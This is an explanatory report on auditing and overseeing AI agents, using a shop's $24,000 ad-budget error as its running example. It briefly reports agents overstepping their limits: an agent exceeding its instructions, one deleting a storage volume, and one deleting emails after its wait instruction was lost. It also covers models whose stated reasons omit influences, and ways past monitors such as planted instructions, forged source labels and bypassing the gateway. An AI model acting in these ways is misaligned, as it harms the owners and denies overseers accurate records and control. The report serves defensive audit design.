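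Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch more errors after being told what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may explain part of that gain. When participants were wrong, they were still about as confident as before.

### A second model as first reader

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval requests with a review by another model. A fast filter blocks any doubtful action, then a slower stage reasons about the blocked actions and allows those it judges safe. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it.

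In the planted-error test, this system blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 per cent. According to Anthropic, the system did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

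At these rates, if an agent made 1,000 requests and ten were wrong, the model would flag about eight of the ten, along with four good requests. The reviewer would see only about 12 of the 1,000 requests and would have good reason to read each one, since most would be real problems. But about two bad requests would go through without anyone seeing them.

Results outside coding are less encouraging. In Yan's simulated day, automated review stopped about 54 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than people stopped when they approved each action themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A shop that uses a model to review actions first should still send the most consequential ones to a person, whatever the model decides.

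In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes did not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The shop's instruction to "spend more on what is selling" is just as vague, and a model could read it as permission to spend $24,000 a day.

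## What must an audit trail record for a decision to be reconstructed?

When a bad request gets past both the reviewer and the software, the shop needs an audit trail to work out what happened. An audit trail is the ordered record of what the agent saw, did and had permission to do. The shop has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### Five questions for an auditor

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor must give and work back to the evidence needed to support it. In a full verdict, the auditor identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part needs its own kind of record, which gives the paper its five dimensions.

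| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the shop's log might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a budget change without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier request that the gateway blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not whoever gave it the task |
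| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence intact? | Someone could have edited it since |

If a log lists all 20 of the night's write actions but gives only the tool name for each, an auditor can count the actions but can't reconstruct any of them. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many actions appear in the log and how many of the necessary details it records for each one. They treat context the same way, because a log that misses one stage out of ten may be missing a single step or a thousand.

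Responsibility is hardest to trace when agents pass work to each other. One agent may hand a task to a second, which uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service. A log of only the last call doesn't show which agents and add-ons led to it. Aegis, the gateway from the earlier tests, records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain behind it.

Nian and colleagues have not yet used the framework for a complete audit of a working system, and they do not say what score on each measure is good enough. They offer a short form, the Auditability Card, with one question for each dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A business could ask a supplier these six questions before buying an agent.

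### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the shop has a rule that budget rises above $500 a day need approval. Its log records the time, the campaign, the old budget and the new one, but has no field for approvals. An auditor finds a rise from $200 to $24,000. The log would be identical whether the owner approved the rise or nobody did, so the auditor cannot use it to determine which happened.

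Nian and colleagues state this generally. Every rule that a program can check requires certain fields, and if one of them is missing from every entry relevant to the rule, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". The proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only when the log contains all its required fields. Recording more entries does not help if they also lack approvals. The same gap makes every other rule that depends on approval undecidable, such as those for refunds, bulk deletions and mass emails.

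Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong. If no budget rose by more than $500, an auditor can tell without an approval field that the shop followed its rule. The proposition does hold for rises above $500, which are the ones the rule is meant to control. It also applies only to rules that a program can check. No extra field would let a program decide whether the agent picked the right "high-value" customers.

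Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found the same gap in recorded runs from three public collections of agent tests. They checked the runs against rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval". Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in the largest collection, AgentDojo, and in eight of the 1,054 records in the other two. None of the collections had real timestamps, so nobody could check a rule such as "approval must be less than a day old".

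Their software treated a missing approval as a violation and flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. If it had treated a missing approval as compliance, it would have passed every unapproved payment. A shop's checking software should have "undecidable" as a third answer, so that staff know to fix the log instead of investigating false alarms or trusting a clean report.

A shop needs a working approval step before its audit trail can record any approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so an approval column would have had nothing to record. In τ-bench, another collection, the agent has to ask before it makes a change, and 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission beforehand.

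The log should also record when the agent did not ask for approval, because a blank field could mean either that nobody approved the action or that the software failed to save the approval. Nian and colleagues raise the same problem for whole stages of a task and suggest marking where each stage begins and ends.

### Why a list of tool calls is too little

A tool-call log for the shop's bad night would show the time, the tool, the campaign, the value 2400000 and the word "success". This is better than a dashboard entry without the amount, but at least four explanations fit it. The agent may have decided on $240 and converted it to cents twice. The sales table may have contained a figure 100 times too high. An outsider may have planted an instruction in something the agent read. Or the owner may have asked for $24,000 and forgotten. The log doesn't show whether the shop needs to fix the conversion,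 correct the database, block the source or talk to the owner.

Kekatos and colleagues give a similar example from banking. In two runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. It pays a supplier in the transaction history in one run, and an account that appears only in an attacker's email in the other. An auditor can tell the runs apart only by comparing the recipient with the results of the earlier calls. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a log needs to include the content of inputs and results.

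The log also doesn't record who or what authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that a message went out but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message, or who can retract it. These histories work well enough for finding bugs, which is mostly what developers designed them to do.

A log of tool calls can miss some of the most important events. When compaction apparently erased Summer Yue's instruction to wait, such a log would have listed the deleted emails but not shown when the instruction disappeared. Shah and Kathrotia therefore record each time the software around the model moves information. They count eight kinds of transfer, including reading a document, compacting a conversation, saving something to long-term memory, restoring an earlier state and handing work to another agent.

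### A test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 multi-step runs, of which 120 were normal and 120 contained a planted fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each:

- The agent read hostile instructions that carried a forged source label.
- Compaction dropped one of the user's constraints.
- The agent's memory kept a claim but lost the limits on how the agent could use it.
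- The agent reused an old approval after a rollback.
- A rollback was incomplete, so the server running the model still held data from the discarded steps.
- A helper agent exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data.

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with tracing based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

| What the log contained | Violations found | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
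|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Standard tracing raised so many false alarms because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked like violations. Ordinary code missed only cases where compaction had lost a constraint by paraphrasing it, because finding those requires a model to compare meanings.

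The researchers then removed parts of their record, which made faulty steps harder to identify. An auditor could identify the faulty step in only 48.3 per cent of faulty runs without the source of each piece of information, 65.0 per cent without approvals and server state, and 83.3 per cent without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite. For comparison, they cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, where the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2 per cent of cases.

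The main weakness of the test is that Shah and Kathrotia both built the system and chose the faults, several of which occur in places that only their system records. The tool-call log revealed 20 of the 120 faults, the size of one category, so its score probably depends on the mix of faults they chose. None of the six categories covered a simple wrong amount like the shop's, which a tool-call log would at least have recorded. The runs were controlled simulations, and a true false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent could produce none in 120 normal runs. The percentages may not carry over to a real business, but the finding that sources matter most for tracing a fault is more likely to, because most of the competing explanations for the shop's budget differ in where the number came from.

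### What the records cost

The median time to write a record was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The average record took up 524 bytes. If the shop's agent makes 1,000 transfers a night, its records will take up about half a megabyte a night, or 190 megabytes a year. A company with a million runs of that size a day would need about half a terabyte daily.

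These figures exclude the full text of documents and conversations, which the software stores separately. An agent that works from screenshots needs far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers. Checks that need a language model also add the time and price of another model call. But for a small shop whose agent works through APIs, the cost of storage doesn't justify keeping a sparse log.

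### A complete record of the budget change

The following table shows what the shop's record should have contained for the $24,000 budget. The dates and sales figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The owner's standing instruction of 2 October, "spend more on what is selling"; nightly run of 3 November, started on schedule at 02:00 |
| Data read | Sales table as it stood at 02:13, with 70 orders in seven days and $32 profit on each before advertising; advertising costs of $1,400 from Meta; saved copies of both results |
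| Model and prompt | Exact version of the model, version 12 of the agent's instructions, version 4 of the budget tool's description |
| Proposed value | Raise the daily budget from $200 to $240 |
| Sent value | 2400000 cents, or $24,000 a day, at 02:14 |
| Authorisation | Access token with permission to manage advertisements; no maximum budget set; no approval requested |
| Platform's reply | Success; a second reading at 02:14 returned a daily budget of $24,000 |
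| Outcome | The owner paused the campaign at 08:14, after it had spent about $6,000 |

With this record, the owner can rule out most explanations in a few minutes. The sales figures are normal and support a modest increase, since each order cost $20 in advertising and earned $32. The agent proposed $240, so the mistake happened between the decision and the request. The authorisation entry also shows that nobody had set a maximum, so the agent was not the only problem.

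Recording the proposed value separately from the sent value also lets a simple program convert the sent value into dollars, compare the two and alert someone at 02:14. The program can do this only if the agent states its decision in a fixed field rather than in a paragraph of reasoning.

The saved copies matter because the sales table keeps changing. Refunds and late orders may alter the week's total by the next afternoon, and the same query would then return figures the agent never saw. The record also needs a number for the night's run that links the budget change to the agent's other actions. If the "high value" marks and the discount email carry the same number, a staff member who opens the email tool can see where the list came from.

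The software should write each entry as the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that supports this and says entries should also identify the agent and the person who authorised it, the sensitivity of the data and the result of any policy check. If the software waits until the end of the run, a crash could erase the evidence. The model should not write the entries itself because it may misreport what it read or why it acted, as Shah and Kathrotia note. If the outcome becomes known only later, the software should record it in a new entry linked to the original.

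The shop cannot produce all of this alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects the agent's developer to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. The business that uses the agent has to configure and protect the logs. If the supplier does not reveal which version of the model was running, the shop has to leave that entry blank, so it should ask whether the supplier will provide this information before signing a contract.

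### Who approved this version of the agent?

The version numbers in the record are useful only if the shop can find out what changed between versions and who allowed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that follows a model from its training data through testing and release to monitoring and incidents, including changes to prompts and settings.

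Their trail treats human decisions the same way as technical events. Each approval is recorded with an owner, a reason and a scope, and so is each waiver, which permits an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version was running, with which prompt, and who had approved it for those customers. At many companies these facts are scattered across emails, tickets and configuration files.

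Nian and colleagues point out that this trail covers the life of the model, not individual runs of an agent, so it leaves out tool calls, retries and handovers. The shop needs records of both the model's history and each run. The record of the budget change shows that version 12 of the instructions was in use. A trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues describe might show that version 12 went live on Monday, that it reworded the passage about currency, and that nobody tested a budget change before approving the new version. That sequence would give the shop good reason to suspect the new wording, but it would not prove that the wording caused the error, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a trail shows the order of events and not their causes.

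They built a small open-source version to demonstrate the idea but have not tested whether it helps investigators. A small shop would get much of the benefit from a dated list of changes with a name and a reason beside each.

### What a model's stated reasons can show

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning isn't prompted by a leading question, as a later admission of error can be, but it may still be incomplete or wrong.

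*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested whether agents do what they say they have decided, using three small or older models in a poker simulator where a program can check each decision. When the models stated their decision on a separate line, their action contradicted it in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases. When software tried to pick the decision out of ordinary prose, the apparent rate was 22 to 26 per cent for two of the models, mostly because the software misread the text. This is a strong argument for recording the proposed value in a fixed field. The shop's error was also a mismatch between decision and action, but the poker test didn't involve converting dollars into cents, so its low error rate may not apply to tasks like the shop's.

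The decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning. In one case the model correctly stated a rule that required a raise, then called because its hand seemed marginal. Such contradictions made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 8 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An auditor who reads a sensible rule in an agent's reasoning should therefore check that the agent applied it.

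Models also leave out things that influenced them. Researchers test this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in this way. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time in their working text but only 28.6 per cent of the time in their final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a shop should save the working text, where its supplier provides it, as well as the agent's summary.

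Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, it provides a quarter of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, explanations provided between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

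However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models predicted the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on into four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved the car into the men. Someone reading only the first explanation would have taken it for a firm principle.

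The shop can test an agent's stated reason for a decision. If the agent wrote that it raised the budget because orders were up, the shop can rerun the same version of the agent on the saved data, edited so that orders stay flat. The test needs several runs because the agent's choices may vary. If the agent still raises the budget in most runs, the stated reason was at best part of the explanation. To make this test possible, the audit trail must record the data and the agent's version.

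### Full records and customers' privacy

A record detailed enough to reconstruct the discount email could contain hundreds of customers' addresses and purchases. The best audit logs are also hard to alter, so a customer's details may remain in the log after the shop has deleted them everywhere else. European data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict but do not settle which remedies would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

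Staff have privacy interests too, since the log shows what each reviewer approved and when. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such logs should not become a pretext for surveillance. They recommend recording facts about a text rather than the text itself, removing sensitive passages, and logging who reads the log.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) sorts the details of each action into three groups. Details that identify nobody, such as the number of attachments, enter the log unchanged. Details that identify someone but matter to a rule enter the log in reduced form. For example, the part of an email address after the @ sign is enough to check a rule against emailing people outside the company. Details that no rule depends on, such as the subject line, stay out. In Oswal's own set of 19 fields, eight never entered the log in their original form.

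Before removing anything, the software computes a fingerprint of the complete request and stores the fingerprint in the log. An auditor who later obtains the original email can check it against the fingerprint, even though the log doesn't contain the email. *Mandato* (2026) describes a similar method for sensitive values. The fingerprint proves nothing if the software computed it from the wrong data, and Oswal concedes that the system receiving it cannot detect the error.

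Reduced details can also reveal more than intended. A small firm's domain, for example, may point to one person. An early version of Oswal's software was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths but missed "patient-record-778812" because it recognised only identifiers that stood alone. Oswal now drops the last part of the path, which is safer than cleaning it. The evidence for the design comes from Oswal's own system and a few private pilots.

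Anyone who can guess the original can use its fingerprint to confirm the guess. For example, an employee could compute the fingerprint of each customer's address and search the log for it. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest fingerprints that require a secret key to compute. They also suggest keeping the full text in a separate store with restricted access.

The shop can put a deletion date on that separate store. It can also encrypt the text and destroy the key on that date, which makes every copy unreadable at once. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) supports this, but notes that the shop has to destroy the master key, since anyone who holds it can recreate the others. It does not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

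Once a record is deleted, its fingerprint can confirm a copy that someone else produces, but it cannot restore the original. If the shop deletes the recipient list after 30 days and a customer complains on day 40, nobody can show why that customer received the email. The shop should keep the list for as long as complaints usually take to arrive. The record of the budget change, by contrast, needs only totals, such as 70 orders and $1,400 in costs, which the shop can keep for years.

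## Can the logs be trusted as evidence?

The shop's record of the $24,000 budget is good evidence only if nobody could have changed it afterwards. A contractor who wrote the faulty conversion, or a supplier facing a claim for $6,000, would have a reason to alter it. The advertising platform and the database also keep records of that night, which the owner can compare with the shop's. But neither was designed for agents, and both leave out things an auditor needs.

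### What Google Ads records

Google Ads keeps a list of account changes that software can query. According to Google's *change_event*, each entry gives the time of the change, the email address of the user who made it, the type of software they used, the fields that changed, and the old and new values. Entries can take up to three minutes to appear.

Suppose the shop's campaign had run on Google, and the agent had used the login of an employee called Maria. A simplified log entry for the bad night would look like this.

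| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 02:14 |
| User email | Maria's address |
| Client type | Google Ads API |
| Changed field | Daily budget |
| Old value | $200 |
| New value | $24,000 |

All of this is correct, but Maria was asleep at the time. The entry doesn't show that an agent made the change, which agent, or why it chose that amount. The client type doesn't help much, because Google's *ChangeClientType* has a single value for everything that uses the API, so the agent, a reporting product and a program written by the shop's own developer would all look the same.

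This problem is older than AI agents. In *Changes made through the API*, Gerő (2017) asked Google how to tell changes made by his company's tool from those made by its customers, because the tool's changes appeared under the customers' names. Google's support team pointed him to a filter that separates API changes from manual ones, but it doesn't separate one API tool from another. According to Google's *About change history*, the user column in the web version of the list might now show "Google Ads API" or a tool's name, which could identify the tool but not the person whose login it used.

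A business can avoid most of this confusion by giving the agent its own login. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Google's *Service Account Workflow* explains how to create one and add it to Google Ads as a user with its own email address and level of access. The agent's changes should then appear under that address. The account keeps working after the employee who set it up leaves, so someone has to remove it when the business retires the agent.

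### Changes that Google's list leaves out

According to Google's *ChangeEventError*, software can retrieve only the last 30 days of changes, and at most 10,000 rows per query. If the owner starts an investigation on 10 December, the API will no longer return the entry for 3 November. The web version goes back two years, but a shop that wants to check its records automatically should copy the entries every day.

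The row limit won't affect a shop with 20 write actions a night, but it could affect a large agency. For longer lists, Google advised starting the next query after the time of the last entry received. Bhargav (2021), in *Change event service issue fetching more than 10k rows*, noticed that several entries can have exactly the same time, so this method can skip some of them. Starting the next query at that time and discarding the duplicates is safer, and the duplicates are easy to identify because each entry has a unique name.

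An empty result from the API's list of changes doesn't prove that nobody changed anything, because the list omits some changes. It leaves out everything done in Google Ads Editor, a desktop program for making many changes at once, although the web version of the list includes these. Google's support team also told Arguinzones (2025), in *Can we get change events for labels added/removed in adGroups?*, that the API's list doesn't cover changes to labels on ad groups.

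### How Meta's activity log compares

Meta's *Ad Account, Activities* lists the fields in Meta's equivalent record, including the person or account that acted, the application, the type of event, the affected object and the time. The application field is an advantage over Google's list because, if the agent connects through its own app, an auditor may be able to distinguish it from other software that uses the same login.

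The log also covers changes to the account's spending limit, so the owner can check whether anyone raised or removed the cap meant to limit the agent. The amounts are less clear, because Meta has one field for "extra information" and doesn't define its contents, whereas Google has separate fields for old and new values. Neither company's log has a field for the reason behind a change. Meta's log returns only one week of data by default, so an owner who runs the standard query on 12 November won't see changes made on 3 November.

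Agents connect to Meta's MCP server through a person's login or a user's access token, so Maria's name could appear in this log too. But Meta offers separate identities for software, called system users. Meta's *Get started with Ads CLI*, the guide to its command-line tool for advertising, requires one and suggests giving it a descriptive name. A shop can check how its agent appears in the log by having it raise a budget by one dollar and reading the entry.

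Platforms could help auditors distinguish changes made by software from those made by people. Spotify's *Get Change History*, for example, has separate categories for changes made by advertisers' staff, Spotify's support staff, API integrations and automatic systems. The category alone doesn't show which software made a change.

### What a database records

Databases can keep several kinds of record, each with a different purpose. PostgreSQL, like most large databases, writes each change to a write-ahead log before it updates the main data files, so that it can repeat the changes after a crash. It reuses the log's space once it no longer needs the old entries, unless the owner archives them.

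An audit extension, such as pgAudit for PostgreSQL, is an add-on that records the commands programs send to the database. A history table is an ordinary table in which a trigger saves the earlier version of a row whenever the row changes.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | Changes to the stored data, in order | Who made them, and what anyone read |
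| Audit extension | Each command, its time and the role that sent it | The rows' earlier values |
| History table | The old and new version of each row, with the time and role | What anyone read, and any table without a trigger |

Suppose the agent marks 400 customers as "high value" with one command that selects everyone who has spent more than $500 this year. The audit extension records the command but not the 400 names, and running the same selection a week later would produce a different group. If a customer asks why they received the discount email, the history table can show whether the agent marked them, and the audit extension can show the rule it used.

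Both records can identify the agent only if it has its own role that no other program uses. Many companies create one service account for a database and give its password to every program that needs access. If the shop's website, email tool and agent all log in as "app", every entry shows "app", and the owner can't tell which of the three made a change.

A program can also attach a label to its connection, such as the number of that night's run, and a trigger can copy the label into the history table. The label helps in finding related entries, but it is weaker evidence than the role. A connected program can usually choose any label it likes, whereas the database checks a password before accepting a role.

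The shop should keep copies of these records outside the database. When the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, any history table on that volume would have been lost too. An administrator can also edit a history table or switch off the audit extension, and may leave no obvious sign of it.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash is a fingerprint of the kind that ties an approval to a particular request. In a hash chain, a program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before it:

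hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that computes the hash. The table shows three entries from the shop's bad night, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, has 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13, read sales table, 70 orders | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, set daily budget to 2400000 cents | 7c1e | b94a |
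| 3 | 02:20, marked 400 customers as high value | b94a | 25d8 |

Suppose the contractor later changes 2400000 to 24000 in entry 2, to make it look as if the agent sent the right amount. A program that checks the chain computes the hash of the altered entry and gets 61f3, which doesn't match the stored b94a. The contractor can replace b94a with 61f3, but entry 3 still contains b94a as its previous hash. If the contractor deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 refers to an entry that no longer exists.

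To hide the edit, the contractor has to put 61f3 into entry 3 and compute a new hash for that entry, say e07c, which makes the whole chain consistent again. A computer can rebuild a chain of thousands of entries in moments, so a chain doesn't protect against someone who controls all of it.

The remedy is to keep the latest hash where that person can't change it. If the shop's accountant received the hash 25d8 by email at 03:00, the rebuilt chain ending in e07c can't be the original. The accountant needs only this hash to check every earlier entry, and learns nothing about the customers or the budget.

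### What the flight recorder tests found

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested a chain of this kind by tampering with a log of 10,000 invented events. It then repeated the test with batching, which combines the hashes of 100 entries into one code, and finally with codes from the batches stored on a public blockchain. The table shows how often a checking program detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and batches | With outside copies as well |
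|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 per cent figure makes the plain chain look weaker than it was. The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, and the chain missed tampering only at the last entry, which has no later entry to expose a change. The batches closed this gap because each batch code also covers its last entry, but someone who controls the whole store could recompute the batch codes too.

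Conflicting versions are harder to catch. An operator could show one complete history to the shop and another to the shop's insurer, and each would pass every internal check. Only comparison with an outside copy exposed the conflict. The tests produced no false alarms. All of these results follow closely from how hashes work, so the tests mainly show that the software worked as designed.

The researchers estimated that making one outside copy for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its records there. A shop doesn't need either, since the paper concludes that a hash chain in write-once storage, which accepts new data but doesn't allow changes to old data, is enough for internal audits. A public blockchain makes sense when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on anyone to hold the copies.

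How often the shop sends out a copy of its logs matters more than where the copy goes. If the shop sends one every hour, on the hour, someone who breaks into the system at 02:50 can still rewrite everything logged since 02:00.

### Events that were never logged

A hash chain protects the entries it contains but cannot reveal events that were never recorded. If the shop's agent found a spare access token and sent a request straight to Meta, the gateway would record nothing, and the chain would have no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* can detect a missing batch, but not an event that never reached its software. Shah and Kathrotia also leave such side channels as an open problem, and their threat model excludes operators who can rewrite the store.

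A chain can also perfectly preserve a false entry, including one supplied by an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment by Kekatos and colleagues in which a single planted line caused a simple check on where data came from to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to link each result to the tool call that produced it and ignore any claims in the text about its source.

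No one can rely on log entries written after an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. Copies stored outside that machine protect only the entries written before the takeover.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects a log entry to whoever holds a particular secret key. The signing program uses that key to create the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Aegis, the gateway described earlier, signs its chained records this way.

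The value of a signature depends on who can use the key. If the agent holds the key, a planted instruction might get it to sign a false entry. The gateway should hold the key instead, but an operator who controls the gateway can then rebuild the chain and sign every entry again, so the outside copy is still necessary.

Signatures are most useful for approvals. Anyone able to write to the log could have added an entry that reads "approved by Maria." *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that an approval carry a signature tied to both the approver and the specific action. If Maria signs a budget with a key that only she can use, the shop can show that someone with her key accepted that exact budget. She would find it hard to deny the approval, and nobody without the key could forge one in her name.

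### Matching the three records

Reconciliation means comparing records from different sources and explaining every difference. Each morning, the shop can compare the agent's own trail, the database's log and the platform's history, much as a bookkeeper compares the accounts with a bank statement.

Matching records of an action is easiest if they all have the same identifier. The gateway can give each request a number, save it in the trail and attach it to the database connection as a label. The fields that Google and Meta list for their own records don't include one for a customer's reference number, so the shop has to match those entries by campaign, amount and time, after converting amounts to the same unit and times to the same time zone. It should allow a few minutes for Google's delay. It can then save the matching Google entry's unique name in its own trail.

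Matching needs these details in separate fields, because searching ordinary text returns too many irrelevant results. In one of the flight recorder tests, a text search for policy checks returned 79 results, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the searches themselves, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation.

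| Mismatch | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The trail has a change that the platform lacks | The platform refused it, the agent never sent it, or the history doesn't cover that kind of change | The platform's reply and the current setting |
| The platform has a change that the trail lacks | A person or another tool made it, the agent bypassed the gateway, or someone deleted an entry | The login, the application and the hash chain |
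| The amounts differ | The trail recorded the intended amount, someone edited it, or the platform adjusted the value | The exact request and the hash chain |
| The trail has one request and the platform has two changes | The software repeated the request after losing the confirmation | The count of uses for that approval |
| The database has a change under the agent's role that the trail lacks | Another program has the agent's password, or the gateway failed to log the action | Where the connection came from |

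A platform change that is missing from the trail needs the quickest response, because a person or program may have a working token outside the shop's controls. Most such changes, though, will be harmless edits by staff. If the agent has its own login, the shop can set an alert for changes under that login alone, and any missing from the trail are worth waking someone for. With a login shared between the agent and Maria, the same alert will go off whenever she adjusts a campaign.

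On the shop's bad night, this comparison would have found nothing wrong. The trail showed that the agent sent $24,000, and Meta set the budget to $24,000, so both records contained the same mistake. Catching it still requires separately comparing the proposed amount with the amount sent.

Agreement between records is also stronger evidence when different people control them. One administrator may be able to alter both the shop's trail and its database log, but Meta offers no way to add, edit or delete entries in its activity log through the API. That makes Meta's log a good check on the shop's staff and suppliers. In a dispute with Meta, such as one over ads that Meta's AI altered, the shop needs evidence that Meta doesn't control. The shop's own trail can provide that if someone outside the shop has been keeping the hashes.

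## What can be undone after a bad action?

By 08:14 the shop's owner had paused the campaign, and the records showed what the agent had done. The shop still had to repair the damage. It could reverse some of the night's changes exactly, but could only limit the harm from others.

### A scale of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full. Whoever makes the repair must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed version, so an email no longer qualifies once it arrives.

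They use a scale with five levels. R0 means an action changes nothing, and R1 means the shop can restore the earlier state exactly. R2 means a known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost. R3 means recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort. R4 means nobody can reverse the action or make up for it. A shop's typical actions rate roughly as follows.

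| Action | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database edit in an open transaction | R1 | The database discards it before anyone else sees it |
| Committed edit, old value saved | R1 | The shop writes the old value back |
| Committed edit, old value not saved | R4 | There is nothing to write back |
| Deletion with a separate backup | R3 | A person has to restore the data, and recent changes may be missing |
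| Deletion without a separate backup | R4 | No copy remains |
| Budget change | R1 for the setting alone | The shop enters the old amount |
| Money already spent on advertising | R3 at best | Only the platform can grant a refund |
| Email already sent | R4 | Customers have received it |
| Customer data already uploaded to a platform | R4 | Deleting the upload doesn't change the fact that the platform received it |

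The level does not measure how bad the action is. A birthday greeting to one customer is R4, while $6,000 of unwanted advertising may be R3.

Irreversible tools seem to be common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are drafts, and each reflects the broadest thing a tool can do. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched, and nearly all the others moved up the scale. MCP gives a buyer little help, because a server can mark a tool as "destructive" but has no standard way to state how to undo what the tool did.

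### What a database can take back

A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A program can cancel a transaction with a rollback command until it commits the transaction. The SQL tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each change before replying to the agent, so a later rollback could not undo it. A shop that relies on transactions for safety should check when its agent's tool commits changes.

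To undo a change after a commit, the shop needs a saved copy of the old data. Soft deletion marks a row as deleted and hides it instead of removing it, so the shop can restore the row by removing the mark. A history table keeps the earlier values of edited rows. Neither helps if the agent can run a real delete command or, as at PocketOS, delete the storage that holds the database.

Point-in-time recovery can handle larger losses. The database loads a full backup and replays its archived write-ahead log up to a chosen moment, such as 02:19, a minute before the agent marked the customers. This removes every later change, including new orders. It is usually safer to restore the data into a separate database and copy back only the rows the agent damaged.

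Waghmare and Sufi showed that a repair can destroy later work. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, a person then edited it, and restoring the saved file erased the person's work every time. For a database, Waghmare and Sufi wrote the old value back only if the row still held the agent's value, so the command did not overwrite later changes. The tests used small invented files and tables, but the same condition is easy to add to a real repair.

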